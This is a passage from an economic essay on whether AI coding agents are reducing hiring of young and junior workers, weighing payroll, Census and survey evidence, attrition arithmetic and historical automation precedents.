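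Agents in late 2026 can therefore do much of the work that Russinovich and Hanselman described as the traditional training ground for beginners, such as simple bug fixes and small, well-specified pieces of code. They are less reliable at working out what a vague request means. OpenAI made a similar distinction in September when it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities.

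*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Over the same period, junior posts became a smaller share of Anthropic's open technical positions, and hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise and implementation. At a growing company, a smaller share doesn't have to mean fewer junior hires. Anthropic is also an unusual employer. Crane and Soto found that about 40% of US coders work in computer systems design and related services, an industry that includes many contractors writing software for other firms.

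Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite figures showing that AI's score on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. AI therefore couldn't do much of a junior developer's work in 2023, so it could have caused a fall in junior hiring that year only if firms were acting on what they expected it to do later.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

Exposure scores can't explain why employment has fallen for young developers but grown for older ones. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that the cause is a difference in what the two groups know. Formal education mostly teaches codified knowledge, which can be written down, while the tacit knowledge in Ide's model comes from practice. AI learns largely from text, so it may replace codified knowledge while making tacit knowledge more valuable.

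Software fits this hypothesis well. Programming languages have manuals, and developers publish enormous amounts of code and discuss errors and fixes in public forums. A new graduate knows much of this material and little else about the job. A senior developer also knows things that often nobody has written down, such as why a company's payment system has an odd workaround and what will break if someone removes it.

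The Stanford team tested the idea by comparing occupations. Employment of young workers fell in occupations that involve codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that involve tacit knowledge. But the relationship with codified knowledge was no longer statistically significant once the team controlled for the share of each occupation's workers who had been to college.

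The pattern might weaken after controlling for college because it partly reflects a worse market for young graduates that has nothing to do with AI, since occupations that rely on codified knowledge also employ many graduates. Or education might be the channel through which AI acts. If people go to college largely to acquire codified knowledge, controlling for college removes part of the effect the test is meant to measure. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors make the same point about their main estimates, which also weaken when they control for education. The two explanations are hard to separate because few occupations employ many graduates but use little codified knowledge.

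People's own reports are consistent with the hypothesis. In Anthropic's June survey, Claude users in their first year of work put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points higher than users with at least 15 years' experience did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgement and an understanding of the context. However, the survey did not include infrequent users, and experienced people may overrate how hard they are to replace.

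### Automating and complementary use

The Anthropic Economic Index classifies conversations by whether AI does a task for someone or helps them do it. In automating use, the person hands over a task with little further input, as when someone tells Claude to translate a document. In augmentative use, the person stays involved, for instance by working through a problem with Claude or asking it to explain something.

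Using this classification, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers fared worse in occupations where AI use is mostly automating. For ages 22 to 25, the regression coefficient was about −0.10 for each standard deviation of automating use (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average occupation). The coefficient was smaller for older workers. In occupations where AI use is mostly complementary, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.

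This is some of the better evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office hiring would have no obvious reason to follow the way people use Claude. But it compares occupations, and people may automate most in occupations that were already routine and declining. The main results also use the index's March 2025 release, which covered only the consumer application.

For software, that release may already be out of date. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that coding was moving from augmentative use in the chat application to more automated workflows that other programs run. In its June report, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and scripts and snippets of code scored 0.53 points higher in Claude Code than in the chat and Cowork products. A classification based only on today's agent sessions would probably put software further towards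 automation.

Using AI to automate tasks doesn't have to be bad for the person who does it. In the June survey, the people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding a new job. This may be because enthusiasts delegate more, although the result barely changed when Anthropic controlled for how long people had used Claude. A junior developer who hands three bug fixes to an agent and checks the results has become more productive. Whether her employer then wants fewer juniors depends partly on how much more software its customers will buy.

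### What managers say they would do

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* gives some idea of how employers choose between AI and beginners. In a survey of managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned each firm a description of either standardised work, such as data maintenance and simple research, or complex work, such as interpreting information and handling complex customer enquiries. Managers were less willing to use AI in place of a beginner when the work needed judgement.

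On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), the average was 3.2 for standardised work, just above the middle of the scale, and 0.54 lower for complex work, just below it. Managers also wanted a person to check the AI's output, and rated the importance of checking at 4.3 out of 5 for standardised work and slightly higher for complex work. Even when an AI replaces a junior, this checking takes up some of a more experienced colleague's time.

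Firms were randomly assigned a task description, so the 0.54 is good evidence that the kind of task affects what managers say. It doesn't measure how many juniors a firm would go without, because the managers didn't have to weigh a salary, the cost of setting up the AI or the quality of the applicants. The average also leaves out managers who ticked only the box saying that their firm already used AI in this way. The example tasks were office work, and only 15% of the firms were in information and communications technology, so applying the result to software requires assuming that managers see a routine bug fix much as they see data maintenance.

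Before they read the scenario, the managers also said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years. For entry-level staff, 31.3% expected it to reduce hiring and 5.5% expected it to increase hiring, compared with 24.9% and 10.1% for experienced staff. In each case more than 60% expected no effect. On balance, managers expected AI to reduce hiring of both groups, although the researchers had predicted that demand for experienced people to work alongside AI would rise.

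Expectations also depended on how business was going. Among firms whose revenue had fallen and that expected it to fall again, 41.9% thought AI would reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms with neither sustained decline nor sustained growth. Firms short of money may be keener to use AI to save on staff. Managers may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which is a reason to be careful with any survey that asks employers why they are hiring less.

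### Software compared with other exposed work

AI can also do beginners' work outside software. Customer service agents answer many questions from written scripts, and clerks fill in standard forms. Anthropic's study of labour market effects used the Eloundou ratings to estimate that language models could in theory do or speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative ones. If theoretical exposure determined when hiring weakened, clerical hiring should weaken at about the same time as software hiring.

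Software's lead is clearer in actual use, where its share of Claude conversations is more than seven times its share of employment. Part of the reason may be that a developer can install a coding agent and test its work the same afternoon, while a company that wants AI to answer its customers has to connect it to their accounts and decide what it is allowed to promise them.

In the Stanford results, the gap between young workers in more and less exposed occupations remains when Brynjolfsson and his co-authors leave out either computer occupations or technology firms. That makes it harder to blame the whole gap on a slump in the technology industry. Someone watching only young developers would also miss part of what is happening to beginners.

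The argument about training costs probably applies more strongly to software than to clerical work. A call centre can usually train a new agent faster than a software firm can train a developer, so it loses less if the agent leaves or if AI makes the job unnecessary a year later. The same fall in the value of a beginner's output could therefore stop a software firm from hiring while a call centre keeps hiring. Customer service might still lose jobs quickly, but more because the work had disappeared than because training was no longer worth the cost.

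## How a workforce shrinks without dismissals

A software firm that needs fewer developers than it has can dismiss some of them, or it can wait for people to leave and not replace them all. The case for watching early-career hiring depends on the assumption that firms mostly wait. AI doesn't force them to, because a coding agent that can do the work of ten new juniors can also do the work of ten already on the payroll.

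### Why firms cut hiring first

The invented junior hire from the discussion of training costs showed one reason a firm might stop hiring before it dismisses anyone. Her expected return had to fall by $9,000 to stop the firm from hiring her, but by $46,000 to make it dismiss her after her first year. If the firm also had to pay three months' severance on her $110,000 salary, dismissing her would cost it another $27,500, so AI would have to reduce her expected return by about $74,000 before the firm dismissed her.

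Rehiring is expensive too. Suppose keeping a developer the firm doesn't currently need costs 40 over a year, net of what she produces, and recruiting and training a replacement would cost 80. The firm should keep her if it thinks it will more likely than not need her again within the year.

When a firm dismisses a developer, it also loses her tacit knowledge of its systems. Dismissals worry the remaining staff too, and those who can most easily find another job may leave first. They are often the people the firm most wants to keep. Cancelling a vacancy avoids these losses and mainly annoys the team that was hoping for help.

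These reasons protect experienced staff more than recent hires, who know less about the firm and have usually earned less severance. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen cite older research on seniority rules, under which firms that dismiss people start with the newest. Beginners are therefore vulnerable whether a firm shrinks with or without dismissals.

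Most of this is reasoning about costs, and there is little direct evidence of how employers weigh them. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026), a post by the economists William Rodgers and Alice Kassens, describes a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market in which firms keep their workers and slow their hiring. Young people suffer first because they depend on new openings to get into work. Rodgers and Kassens infer employers' caution from national figures, in which job openings have fallen since April 2023 while layoffs have stayed low. They attribute the slowdown more to the business cycle than to AI, but a firm would have much the same reasons for keeping its current staff in either case.

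A firm that shrinks by not replacing people who leave can't choose who goes, so it may lose its database specialist and keep people whose work has disappeared. It also can't shrink faster than people leave. If 10% of staff leave each year, a complete hiring freeze removes only 10% of posts in the first year, so a firm that has to cut 20% in that year will need dismissals. The prediction that hiring falls first therefore depends on AI reducing the need for developers fairly slowly.

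### The arithmetic of attrition

Suppose a firm has 1,000 developers and 10% leave each year. It has kept its headcount steady by hiring 100 people a year. It now cuts hiring to 50 and dismisses nobody.

| Year | Headcount at start | Leavers | Hires | Hires as a share of starting headcount | Headcount at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 5.0% | 950 |
| 2 | 950 | 95 | 50 | 5.3% | 905 |
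| 3 | 905 | about 90 | 50 | 5.5% | about 865 |

After three years, the firm's developer workforce has shrunk by more than an eighth. The firm hired 50 people every year, so the hire rate rose from 5.0% to 5.5% only because the workforce got smaller. The number of leavers fell for the same reason. Each developer was as likely to leave in the third year as in the first, so the fall doesn't show greater job security.

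In general, if a firm hires *h* people a year and a share *s* of its staff leaves, its headcount after *t* years is

*h*/*s* + (*N*₀ − *h*/*s*) × (1 − *s*)^*t*

where *N*₀ is the headcount at the start. In the example, this is 500 + 500 × 0.9^*t*. The firm is heading for 500 developers, and it takes between six and seven years to get halfway there. At 500, its 50 hires a year are again 10% of headcount. The hire rate has then recovered completely, even though the firm still offers half as many jobs as it used to.

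Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate hire rates from payroll data in much the same way, dividing twelve months of hires by headcount at the start of that period. A recovering hire rate in their data could therefore mean that firms are hiring more or that headcount has fallen, and the number of hires distinguishes the two.

The example also holds the leaving rate fixed, but people quit less when many firms cut hiring at once, because there are fewer openings elsewhere. If the leaving rate dropped from 10% to 7%, the firm would end the first year with 980 developers instead of 950, and to reach 950 it would have to hire only 20 people. Fewer quits can lead to fewer hires, which lead to fewer quits at other firms. The Stanford team similarly warns that hiring and exits may depend on each other, so a fall in hires doesn't have to start with a decision that the firm needs fewer people.

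### Why a narrow age band shrinks faster

Even if employers cut hiring equally across all ages, the cut can look aimed at young workers if their age band is narrower than the others, because people age out of a narrow band sooner.

Suppose an occupation has 200 people aged 22 to 25 and 1,500 aged 26 to 40. Each year, about a quarter of the younger group turns 26 and about one in fifteen of the older group turns 41. Another 10% of each group leaves the occupation. Those who turn 26 move into the older group, so it needs fewer hires to stay the same size. Employers then cut hiring by 30% in both groups.

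| | Aged 22 to 25 | Aged 26 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount before the cut | 200 | 1,500 |
| Leave the band by ageing, each year | 50 | 100 |
| Leave the occupation, each year | 20 | 150 |
| Arrive from the younger band, each year | – | 50 |
| Hires needed to stay level | 70 | 200 |
| Hires after a 30% cut | 49 | 140 |
| Headcount after one year | 179 | 1,440 |
| Headcount after two years | 165 | 1,385 |
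| Change over two years | −17% | −8% |

The young band depends more on hiring because it has to replace 35% of its people every year, compared with about 13% for the older band. If hiring falls by 30%, the young band shrinks by 10.5% in the first year and the older band by about 4%.

In this example, the gap between the two bands widens to about 11 percentage points after three or four years and then slowly closes, because both bands are heading for the same 30% fall and the young band gets there sooner. A single cut in hiring can therefore keep widening an age gap for several years, even if hiring gets no worse after the first year.

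The width of the age band also changes the result. The Census Bureau's records use a band of 22 to 24 year-olds. About a third of them age out each year, so the same 30% cut shrinks the band by 20% in two years instead of 17%. A study of the narrower band could report a larger fall even if employers made the same cut.

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet used this argument against the Stanford results in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026). Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic. They imagine a profession with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, which stops hiring for a year and lays nobody off. The number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls by 25%, since nobody replaces those who turn 26, and every other age group stays the same size. The profession as a whole shrinks by only about 2%.

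They also looked for the same pattern in online job advertisements collected by the company Lightcast. In the occupations most exposed to AI, advertisements for junior and senior posts had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, and the junior ones had levelled off sooner. This fits a general hiring freeze better than a freeze on junior hiring. However, Lightcast infers seniority from job titles and descriptions. Junior hiring could also have fallen more than senior hiring, despite the parallel fall in advertisements, if employers filled their senior posts but left the junior ones unfilled.

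Past recessions show that a gap like this can open without generative AI. Meng and Chen ranked US industries by their exposure to today's AI and compared 22 to 24 year-olds with 35 to 44 year-olds over three periods, using Census Bureau records for 21 states. In each period, young workers' employment in the most exposed industries fell relative to other industries. After subtracting the same comparison for the older group, the fall was about 15% after the 2001 recession, 18% after the 2008–09 recession and 16% since 2022. The recent period differs mainly in what happened to the older workers. Their employment in exposed industries fell by about 7% in each of the earlier periods, but since 2022 it seems to have risen slightly, by an amount too small to distinguish from zero.

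### The Stanford team's reply

Iscenko and Curto Millet were responding to the August 2025 version of the Stanford paper. In the August 2026 version, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors accept part of their argument, agreeing that the number of young workers in exposed jobs depends heavily on hiring. They explain that exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of the people who do them start work at 22 or later. People often start less exposed jobs at 18, and some of them enter the 22 to 25 age group just by getting older.

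This difference can create a gap between exposed and less exposed young workers even if employers cut hiring by the same percentage for both. Suppose the 200 young people in the example are in exposed jobs, and another 200 are in less exposed ones. The less exposed band needs only 40 hires a year to stay at 200, because another 30 people turn 22 while already in the job. Those 30 come from a group of 120 workers aged 18 to 21, which ages and loses people at the same rates. If all hiring falls by 30%, the exposed band shrinks by 17% in two years and the less exposed band by about 11%. The exposed band is then about 7% smaller than if it had kept pace with the less exposed one, and this shortfall barely grows afterward.

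The measured shortfall is 19%, but the bigger problem for this explanation is that young workers' employment grew in the less exposed occupations. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22 to 25 year-olds fell by about 11% in the Stanford team's two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. An equal hiring freeze would have reduced employment in both. Workers age at the same rate in every occupation, so ageing can explain why a cut in hiring hurts the young most, but not why their employment fell in the more exposed occupations and rose in the others. Hiring must have changed differently in the two sets of occupations.

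The change in hiring doesn't have to be large. In the invented young band, a permanent 14% cut in hires would reduce headcount by 11% over the same period, and a 13% increase would raise it by 10%.

Iscenko and Curto Millet agree with the Stanford team that hiring fell more in exposed occupations, but they attribute this to the rise in interest rates that began in 2022. The Stanford team disputes that explanation in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026).

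The three other parts of the Stanford reply vary in strength. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors say that firms have cut hiring of exposed young workers below the rate that would replenish the group, and that they do not find this for other types of workers. The first claim comes close to restating the result, because if a band shrinks and people leave it no faster than before, arrivals must have fallen below the number needed to maintain it. The contrast with other groups is stronger evidence. The team also reports that the rate at which people age out of the bands has not changed much. That rules out the explanation that people are leaving the young band faster than they used to, but not Iscenko and Curto Millet's mechanism, which works with a constant ageing rate.

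The most useful evidence comes from jobs where workers are replaced in similar ways. The Stanford team finds a similar gap between more and less exposed jobs among 18 to 21-year-olds, although the sample is smaller and the numbers fluctuate more. The gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree. Among these, the least exposed occupations grew and the most exposed declined, with a visible gap among workers up to age 30. People can start either kind of job at 18, so a difference in starting age is unlikely to be the cause.

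This reply is weaker for software development, which is mostly graduate work. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, but the size of the fall depended less on exposure to AI. The best evidence for the reply therefore comes from jobs unlike a junior developer's, and a general slump in graduate hiring is harder to rule out for developers than for receptionists.

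Employment of experienced workers, aged 35 to 49, in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10% over the same period. In the example, a 30% cut in hiring at all ages shrinks the older age group by 8% in two years. Employment could still have grown during a general hiring slowdown if these occupations would otherwise have expanded quickly, but it seems very unlikely that firms cut experienced hiring as deeply as junior hiring.

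### How earlier automation reached young workers

Economists have found this pattern in occupations that were losing work to machines or offshoring long before AI could write code. Autor and Dorn (2009), in *This Job is "Getting Old"*, reasoned that older workers tend to stay in a declining occupation because they would lose the skills specific to it if they left. Young people have less to lose and go elsewhere, and firms may stop hiring them for these jobs. The average age of workers in a shrinking occupation should therefore rise.

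Autor and Dorn tested this on 330 US occupations between 1980 and 2005, when the average worker became 3.3 years older. For each percentage point of total employment that an occupation lost, its workers aged by an additional 0.78 years, and the share under 30 fell by an additional 2.7 percentage points. A full point is a large loss, since the average occupation had only about 0.3% of employment. An occupation that lost a tenth of a point would have aged by about an extra month. Occupations with more routine tasks, such as clerical work, also aged faster, even after accounting for how much they shrank.

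If software's workforce gets older over the next decade, that will suggest the occupation offers fewer openings than it did. Ageing alone won't show that AI is responsible, because a workforce can age when an occupation declines for any reason. Autor and Dorn also compared the same occupations years apart, so their figures don't separate young people who left from those who never entered.

*The Dynamics of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich, Nekarda and Siu, 2020) follows individuals from month to month in the Current Population Survey, the main US household survey of work, and counts moves into and out of routine jobs. The number of these jobs fell mainly because people without work became less likely to move into them, and the change among young people mattered most. This is the closest precedent for the prediction about developers, since the technological change was gradual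 and the workforce shrank largely because fewer people entered it.

German factories adjusted in a similar way. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and Woessner found that industrial robots reduced local manufacturing employment, while new service jobs offset the loss. Existing factory workers tended to stay with the same employer, often doing different tasks. Most of the burden fell on young people entering the labour market, some of whom chose university over vocational training. German firms find it harder to dismiss staff than American firms do, which probably shifted more of the adjustment to newcomers.

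Telephone operators had the opposite experience. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, then the dominant US telephone company, installed mechanical switches in over half of its network to replace the operators who connected local calls. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) found in *Answering the Call of Automation* that when a city changed over, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

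Yet the employment rate of young women who reached working age afterwards did not fall. They became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers, and some of those jobs paid less. But women who were already operators were less likely to be working ten years later than both similar women in the same city and operators in cities that had not changed over. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

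The speed of the change may explain the difference. In their 2020 working paper, Feigenbaum and Gross cite AT&T memos that put operator turnover at up to 40% a year, and they describe two to three years of preparation before each changeover. At that rate, an exchange that stopped hiring when preparations began would have lost 64% to 78% of its operators by the changeover, close to the cut of up to 70% to 80% that AT&T's engineers projected for large cities. But the exchange needed operators to connect calls until the changeover, which took only a few minutes, so it could not shrink its staff gradually, as a software firm can while AI takes over one kind of bug fix after another.

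The precedents suggest that slow automation mainly hurts people trying to enter an occupation, while sudden automation mainly hurts those already in it. But there are only a few cases, from different countries and periods. If coding agents improved so fast that a firm could do without most of its developers within a year, software would look more like the telephone exchanges, and experienced developers could lose more than beginners.

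### Who bears the loss when nobody offers the job

The fall in headcount understates how many people miss out on a job. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of a telephone company with 40% annual turnover, which has to hire 40 new operators each year to keep 100, so over ten years those 100 posts might employ 400 different women. They estimate that the changeovers may have closed off an entry-level job for as many as 10% to 15% of the women in the largest affected cohorts, even though operators made up only about 2% of young women's employment at any one time.

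The same happens in the hypothetical band of young developers. The 30% cut removes 21 hires a year. After five years, the band has had 105 fewer hires but is only 53 people smaller.

How much people lose when they aren't hired depends on what other work they can get. Most of the young women who did not become telephone operators got other jobs, but Feigenbaum and Gross found that this recovery failed in cities that relied on manufacturing and in places where the Great Depression had left little demand for workers. Autor and Dorn found that as routine jobs declined in places that had started out with many of them, young workers who had been to college moved partly into better-paid professional work, while workers without college ended up in low-paid service and manual jobs.

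Since 2022, growth in occupations less exposed to AI has made up for most of the decline in young Americans' employment in more exposed ones. In the Stanford data, the decline in exposed occupations took about 6 percentage points off total employment at ages 22 to 25, but growth elsewhere limited the overall fall to 1.9%. Employment rose in every older age group, by as much as 11%. These figures count jobs, so they include a graduate who trained to write software and now works in a shop, but they cannot show how much pay or training that graduate has lost.

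Unlike some dismissed developers, a graduate whom nobody hires gets no severance and may not qualify for US unemployment insurance, which generally requires a recent work record. It is also impossible to identify which graduates missed out. When a firm hires 50 developers instead of 100, neither the firm nor the applicants know which other 50 it would have hired.

The loss may also outlast the freeze. If a firm stops hiring beginners for two years and then starts again, it can fill its junior posts with new graduates, whose knowledge is fresh. People who graduated during the freeze would compete with these new graduates for junior posts, and with more experienced developers hired before the freeze for posts one level up.

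## Hires and exits of young workers since 2022

If firms have mostly cut back on hiring young people rather than dismissed them, records of hires and exits should show it. Researchers have checked payroll files, Census Bureau job records, household interviews and online résumés. Nearly all find fewer hires. They disagree more about exits, partly because they count them in different ways.

### The gap in the payroll records

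The most detailed source is the ADP sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues keep only firms with payroll records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that a company joining or leaving ADP doesn't look like a change in employment. The resulting sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. ADP has no job title for about 30% of them, and the team fills in missing titles where possible from the same person's record in another month.

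The 19% shortfall reflects both an 11% fall in young people's employment in the more exposed occupations and a 10% rise in the less exposed ones (1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19). If their employment in the less exposed occupations had not changed, the shortfall would have been 11%.

The gap has widened to 19%, from 15% by the same measure in the data to July 2025. Earlier versions of the paper put the decline at 13% and then, in November 2025, at 16%, but those figures came from a regression that allowed for shocks to individual firms, so they aren't comparable with the 19%. The regression's estimates are also sensitive to method. After the team improved its occupation codes and applied the original rules for choosing firms, the estimated fall for the most exposed fifth of occupations shrank from about 11% to about 5%, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For the next most exposed fifth,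 the estimate stayed at 10% to 12%.

In a simpler comparison of occupations, the gap is concentrated among the youngest workers. At ages 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference was about 5 points at ages 26 to 30, and there was none at 35 to 40.

Total employment at the firms in the sample still grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a large fall among them has little effect on the total. Even in the most exposed fifth, young people's employment rose in about 30% of occupations, compared with about 60% in the least exposed fifth.

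Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell in every region of the United States, from about 7% in the South to about 21% in the West. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's October 2026 dashboard, employment in that fifth has shrunk since November 2022 by an average of 4.5% a year for young women and 2.5% a year for young men. Over the latest year it shrank by 5.4% for young women and 3.1% for young men, so the decline had not slowed.

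### Hires and exits at the same firms

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use ADP's records to count hires, when a worker is on a firm's payroll but was not the month before, and separations, when a worker is no longer on it.

Since 2022, hire rates and separation rates have fallen at all ages, in both the most and the least exposed occupations. The separation rate for young workers in exposed jobs fell by at least as much as the rate for other young workers. If employers were pushing young people out of exposed jobs, it should have risen or fallen by less. The difference appeared in hiring, where young people in exposed occupations fell behind young people elsewhere after 2022. Moves between more and less exposed occupations, which could also have reduced the number of young workers in exposed jobs, did not change much.

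The early-sign argument predicted this result, but hiring and separations in the two groups had already moved differently before 2022. When the pandemic began in 2020, hiring fell less in exposed occupations and separations fell more, probably because office staff could work from home. Both rates had largely recovered by 2022, so the comparison starts soon after a period when exposed workers had done unusually well.

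The Stanford team also calculated the share of new hires who were young in each occupation and state. Between 2019 and 2025, that share fell by about 1.1 percentage points for each standard deviation of AI exposure. The corresponding drop was already about 0.5 points in 2022, a year that was nearly over when ChatGPT was released. By the same measure, the share was also 0.4 points lower in 2018 than in 2019. Exposed occupations have become less open to beginners, but a little less than half of the change since 2019 clearly predates ChatGPT, and the 2018 figure suggests that 2019 may have been an unusually high baseline.

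### What the Census Bureau's records add

ADP's clients are not a random sample of employers, so it matters whether government records show the same thing. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used Census Bureau records that link workers to employers. These records identify a worker's industry but not their occupation, so the unit of comparison is an industry in a state, such as computer systems design in Texas. A receptionist at a software company therefore counts as exposed to AI, while a programmer at a supermarket chain may not.

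Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of these combinations over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries stayed stable. Tucker attributes most of the fall to an immediate and persistent drop in hires. The pattern appears in most sectors, although a few dominate the most exposed group.

By early 2025 the hire rate had largely recovered, but only because there were fewer young workers to divide by, as in the invented firm that kept hiring 50 developers a year while its workforce shrank. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen rebuilt Tucker's measures from the same public data and compared the year to March 2025 with the last year before the change. Relative to other industries, the number of young hires who were still employed at the end of the quarter had fallen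 by about 18% in exposed industries, but the hire rate had fallen by only about 6%. The number of exits from established jobs had fallen by about 15%, but the exit rate had hardly changed, because there were fewer young workers and they were about as likely to leave as before.

Tucker finds that backfills and job gains for young workers fell abruptly relative to those of older workers in the same industries when ChatGPT was released. That was too early for AI to have taken over much of beginners' work, so most of the initial drop must be due to employers' expectations of AI or some other change in the same months. Tucker also finds some evidence that the trends had begun to shift around the start of the pandemic.

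### Two ways of counting exits

Meng and Chen's main finding is that the split between hires and exits depends on how one treats very short jobs. Someone who starts on 10 January and leaves on 20 March adds one hire and one exit to the records, but doesn't change headcount from one quarter to the next because they are on the payroll at neither the start nor the end of the quarter.

The table gives Meng and Chen's two accounts of the 16% fall since 2022 described earlier, measured relative to both other industries and older workers. The figures are in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes but, unlike percentages, add up exactly.

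| Contribution to the change in employment | Counting every job | Leaving out jobs that began and ended in the same quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Hires | −4.6 | −14.8 |
| Exits | −19.1 | −8.9 |
| Hires and exits together | −23.7 | −23.7 |
| Ageing and differences in definitions | +5.9 | +5.9 |
| Change in employment | −17.8 | −17.8 |

When every job is counted, exits account for four-fifths of the fall in headcount. When short jobs are excluded, hires account for more than 60% of it. The second calculation better explains why headcount fell, because each short job adds both a hire and an exit, which cancel out. Its estimates are also more precise. However, it would miss a firm that had started letting beginners go after a few weeks, and a change like that could explain part of the difference between the two sets of estimates.

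Even the second account gives exits a bigger role than the Stanford team does, probably because it compares young workers with older ones. Among young people alone, the exit rate in exposed industries changed almost exactly as it did in other industries. If 35- to 44-year-olds in exposed industries became less likely to leave, young people's exits would look high by comparison even if they had not risen.

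Relative to other industries, the hire rate in exposed industries fell proportionally more for 35 to 44 year-olds than for young workers. This is partly because the hire rate divides hires by headcount, and young headcount in exposed industries fell by about 13% while older headcount did not fall. But the pattern also fits a hiring slowdown across all ages that hurt young workers more because they depend more on being hired.

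Employment can fall mostly through reduced hiring without AI as the cause. When short jobs are excluded, hires also accounted for most of the decline after the 2001 recession, contributing −14.3 log points compared with −8.7 for exits. After the 2008–09 recession, exits contributed more, at −11.5 log points compared with −3.0 for hires.

### Where the missing hires would have come from

A fall in hires can mean that unemployed people are finding work more slowly, that employed people are changing jobs less, or that students are failing to get a first job. Researchers can distinguish these cases with the Current Population Survey, which interviews the same households in successive months.

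In *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas divided occupations into three equal-sized groups by exposure and compared people aged 20 to 24 with those aged 25 to 55. They used twelve-month averages because the survey includes few young people in each group. The employment share of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025.

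Young people in those occupations did not become more likely to move from a job into unemployment. Unemployed people's chances of finding work fell by similar amounts in all groups. Atkinson and Yamco found a difference among people entering the labour force, in the share who had a job in their first month instead of starting out unemployed. Among young entrants, this share held steady only for jobs with low exposure. For the most exposed jobs, it had fallen by more than three percentage points since its peak in November 2023.

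Graduates who can't find a first job in their field are hard to identify in unemployment figures by occupation, because the survey records an unemployed person's last job. A computer science graduate who worked in a café while studying and now can't find a programming job counts as an unemployed café worker.

Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, used the same survey up to May 2026 but included workers of all ages. They sorted unemployed people by their last occupation, so their results reflect people who have already worked more than new graduates. The group most exposed to AI, occupations in which it could affect at least three-quarters of the tasks, makes up only 4% of the labour force. Software developers are the largest occupation in that group.

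The unemployment rate in this group rose by 1.4 percentage points after the end of 2022, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 points in the other groups. The main reason was that unemployed people took longer to find work. The job-loss rate also rose slightly more than in the other groups, but this difference was much smaller than the one in job-finding.

A simple formula shows how unemployment can rise that much without more job losses. If a share *s* of employed people lose their jobs each month and a share *f* of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at

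*s* / (*s* + *f*)

In Ahn and Carollo's top group, the job-separation rate averaged 0.8% and the job-finding rate averaged 24.4% between 2012 and 2026, which gives an unemployment rate of 3.2%. If the job-finding rate fell to 18% and the separation rate stayed the same, unemployment would rise to 4.3%.

People in the top group also changed employers less. Job-switching began to recover across the economy in the second half of 2025, but not for them. At the same time, they became more likely to report that their duties had changed while they stayed with the same employer. Firms seem to have been reorganizing existing employees' work instead of hiring. Ahn and Carollo also see signs of a hiring recovery in the first half of 2026 among workers in highly exposed occupations in industries that use AI heavily.

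The two studies differ on whether AI exposure made it harder for unemployed people to find work. Atkinson and Yamco found no such effect, but their most exposed group is a third of all employment and includes secretaries and shop supervisors. Ahn and Carollo's group is much narrower and centred on developers, so it would show a problem that the broader group dilutes.

Meng and Chen also used the household survey, up to September 2026. After allowing for older workers, they found almost no employment gap between young workers in more and less exposed occupations until mid-2025, and a gap of about 12% after that. The number of young people in exposed occupations had hardly changed. Employment of young people in other occupations had grown by about 8%, and so had employment of older workers in exposed ones. These figures suggest a lack of job growth more than a loss of jobs. But the gap shrinks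 to about 2% when every combination of occupation and state gets equal weight, so the estimate is fragile.

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a US think tank, agrees that hiring is the problem but does not think AI is the cause. In one post in its *Class of 2026* series, EPI attributes much of the weak job market for young graduates to a low hire rate. In another, it notes that unemployment has risen over three years among young workers both with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

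### Firms that adopted AI

The studies above all infer AI's influence from the kind of work people do. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) tried to identify the firms that use it in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. They combined LinkedIn profiles with job advertisements, covering about 285,000 US firms and 62 million workers, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had ever advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. They used a language model to separate these advertisements from ones that merely mentioned AI, such as an advertisement for a customer service job at an AI company.

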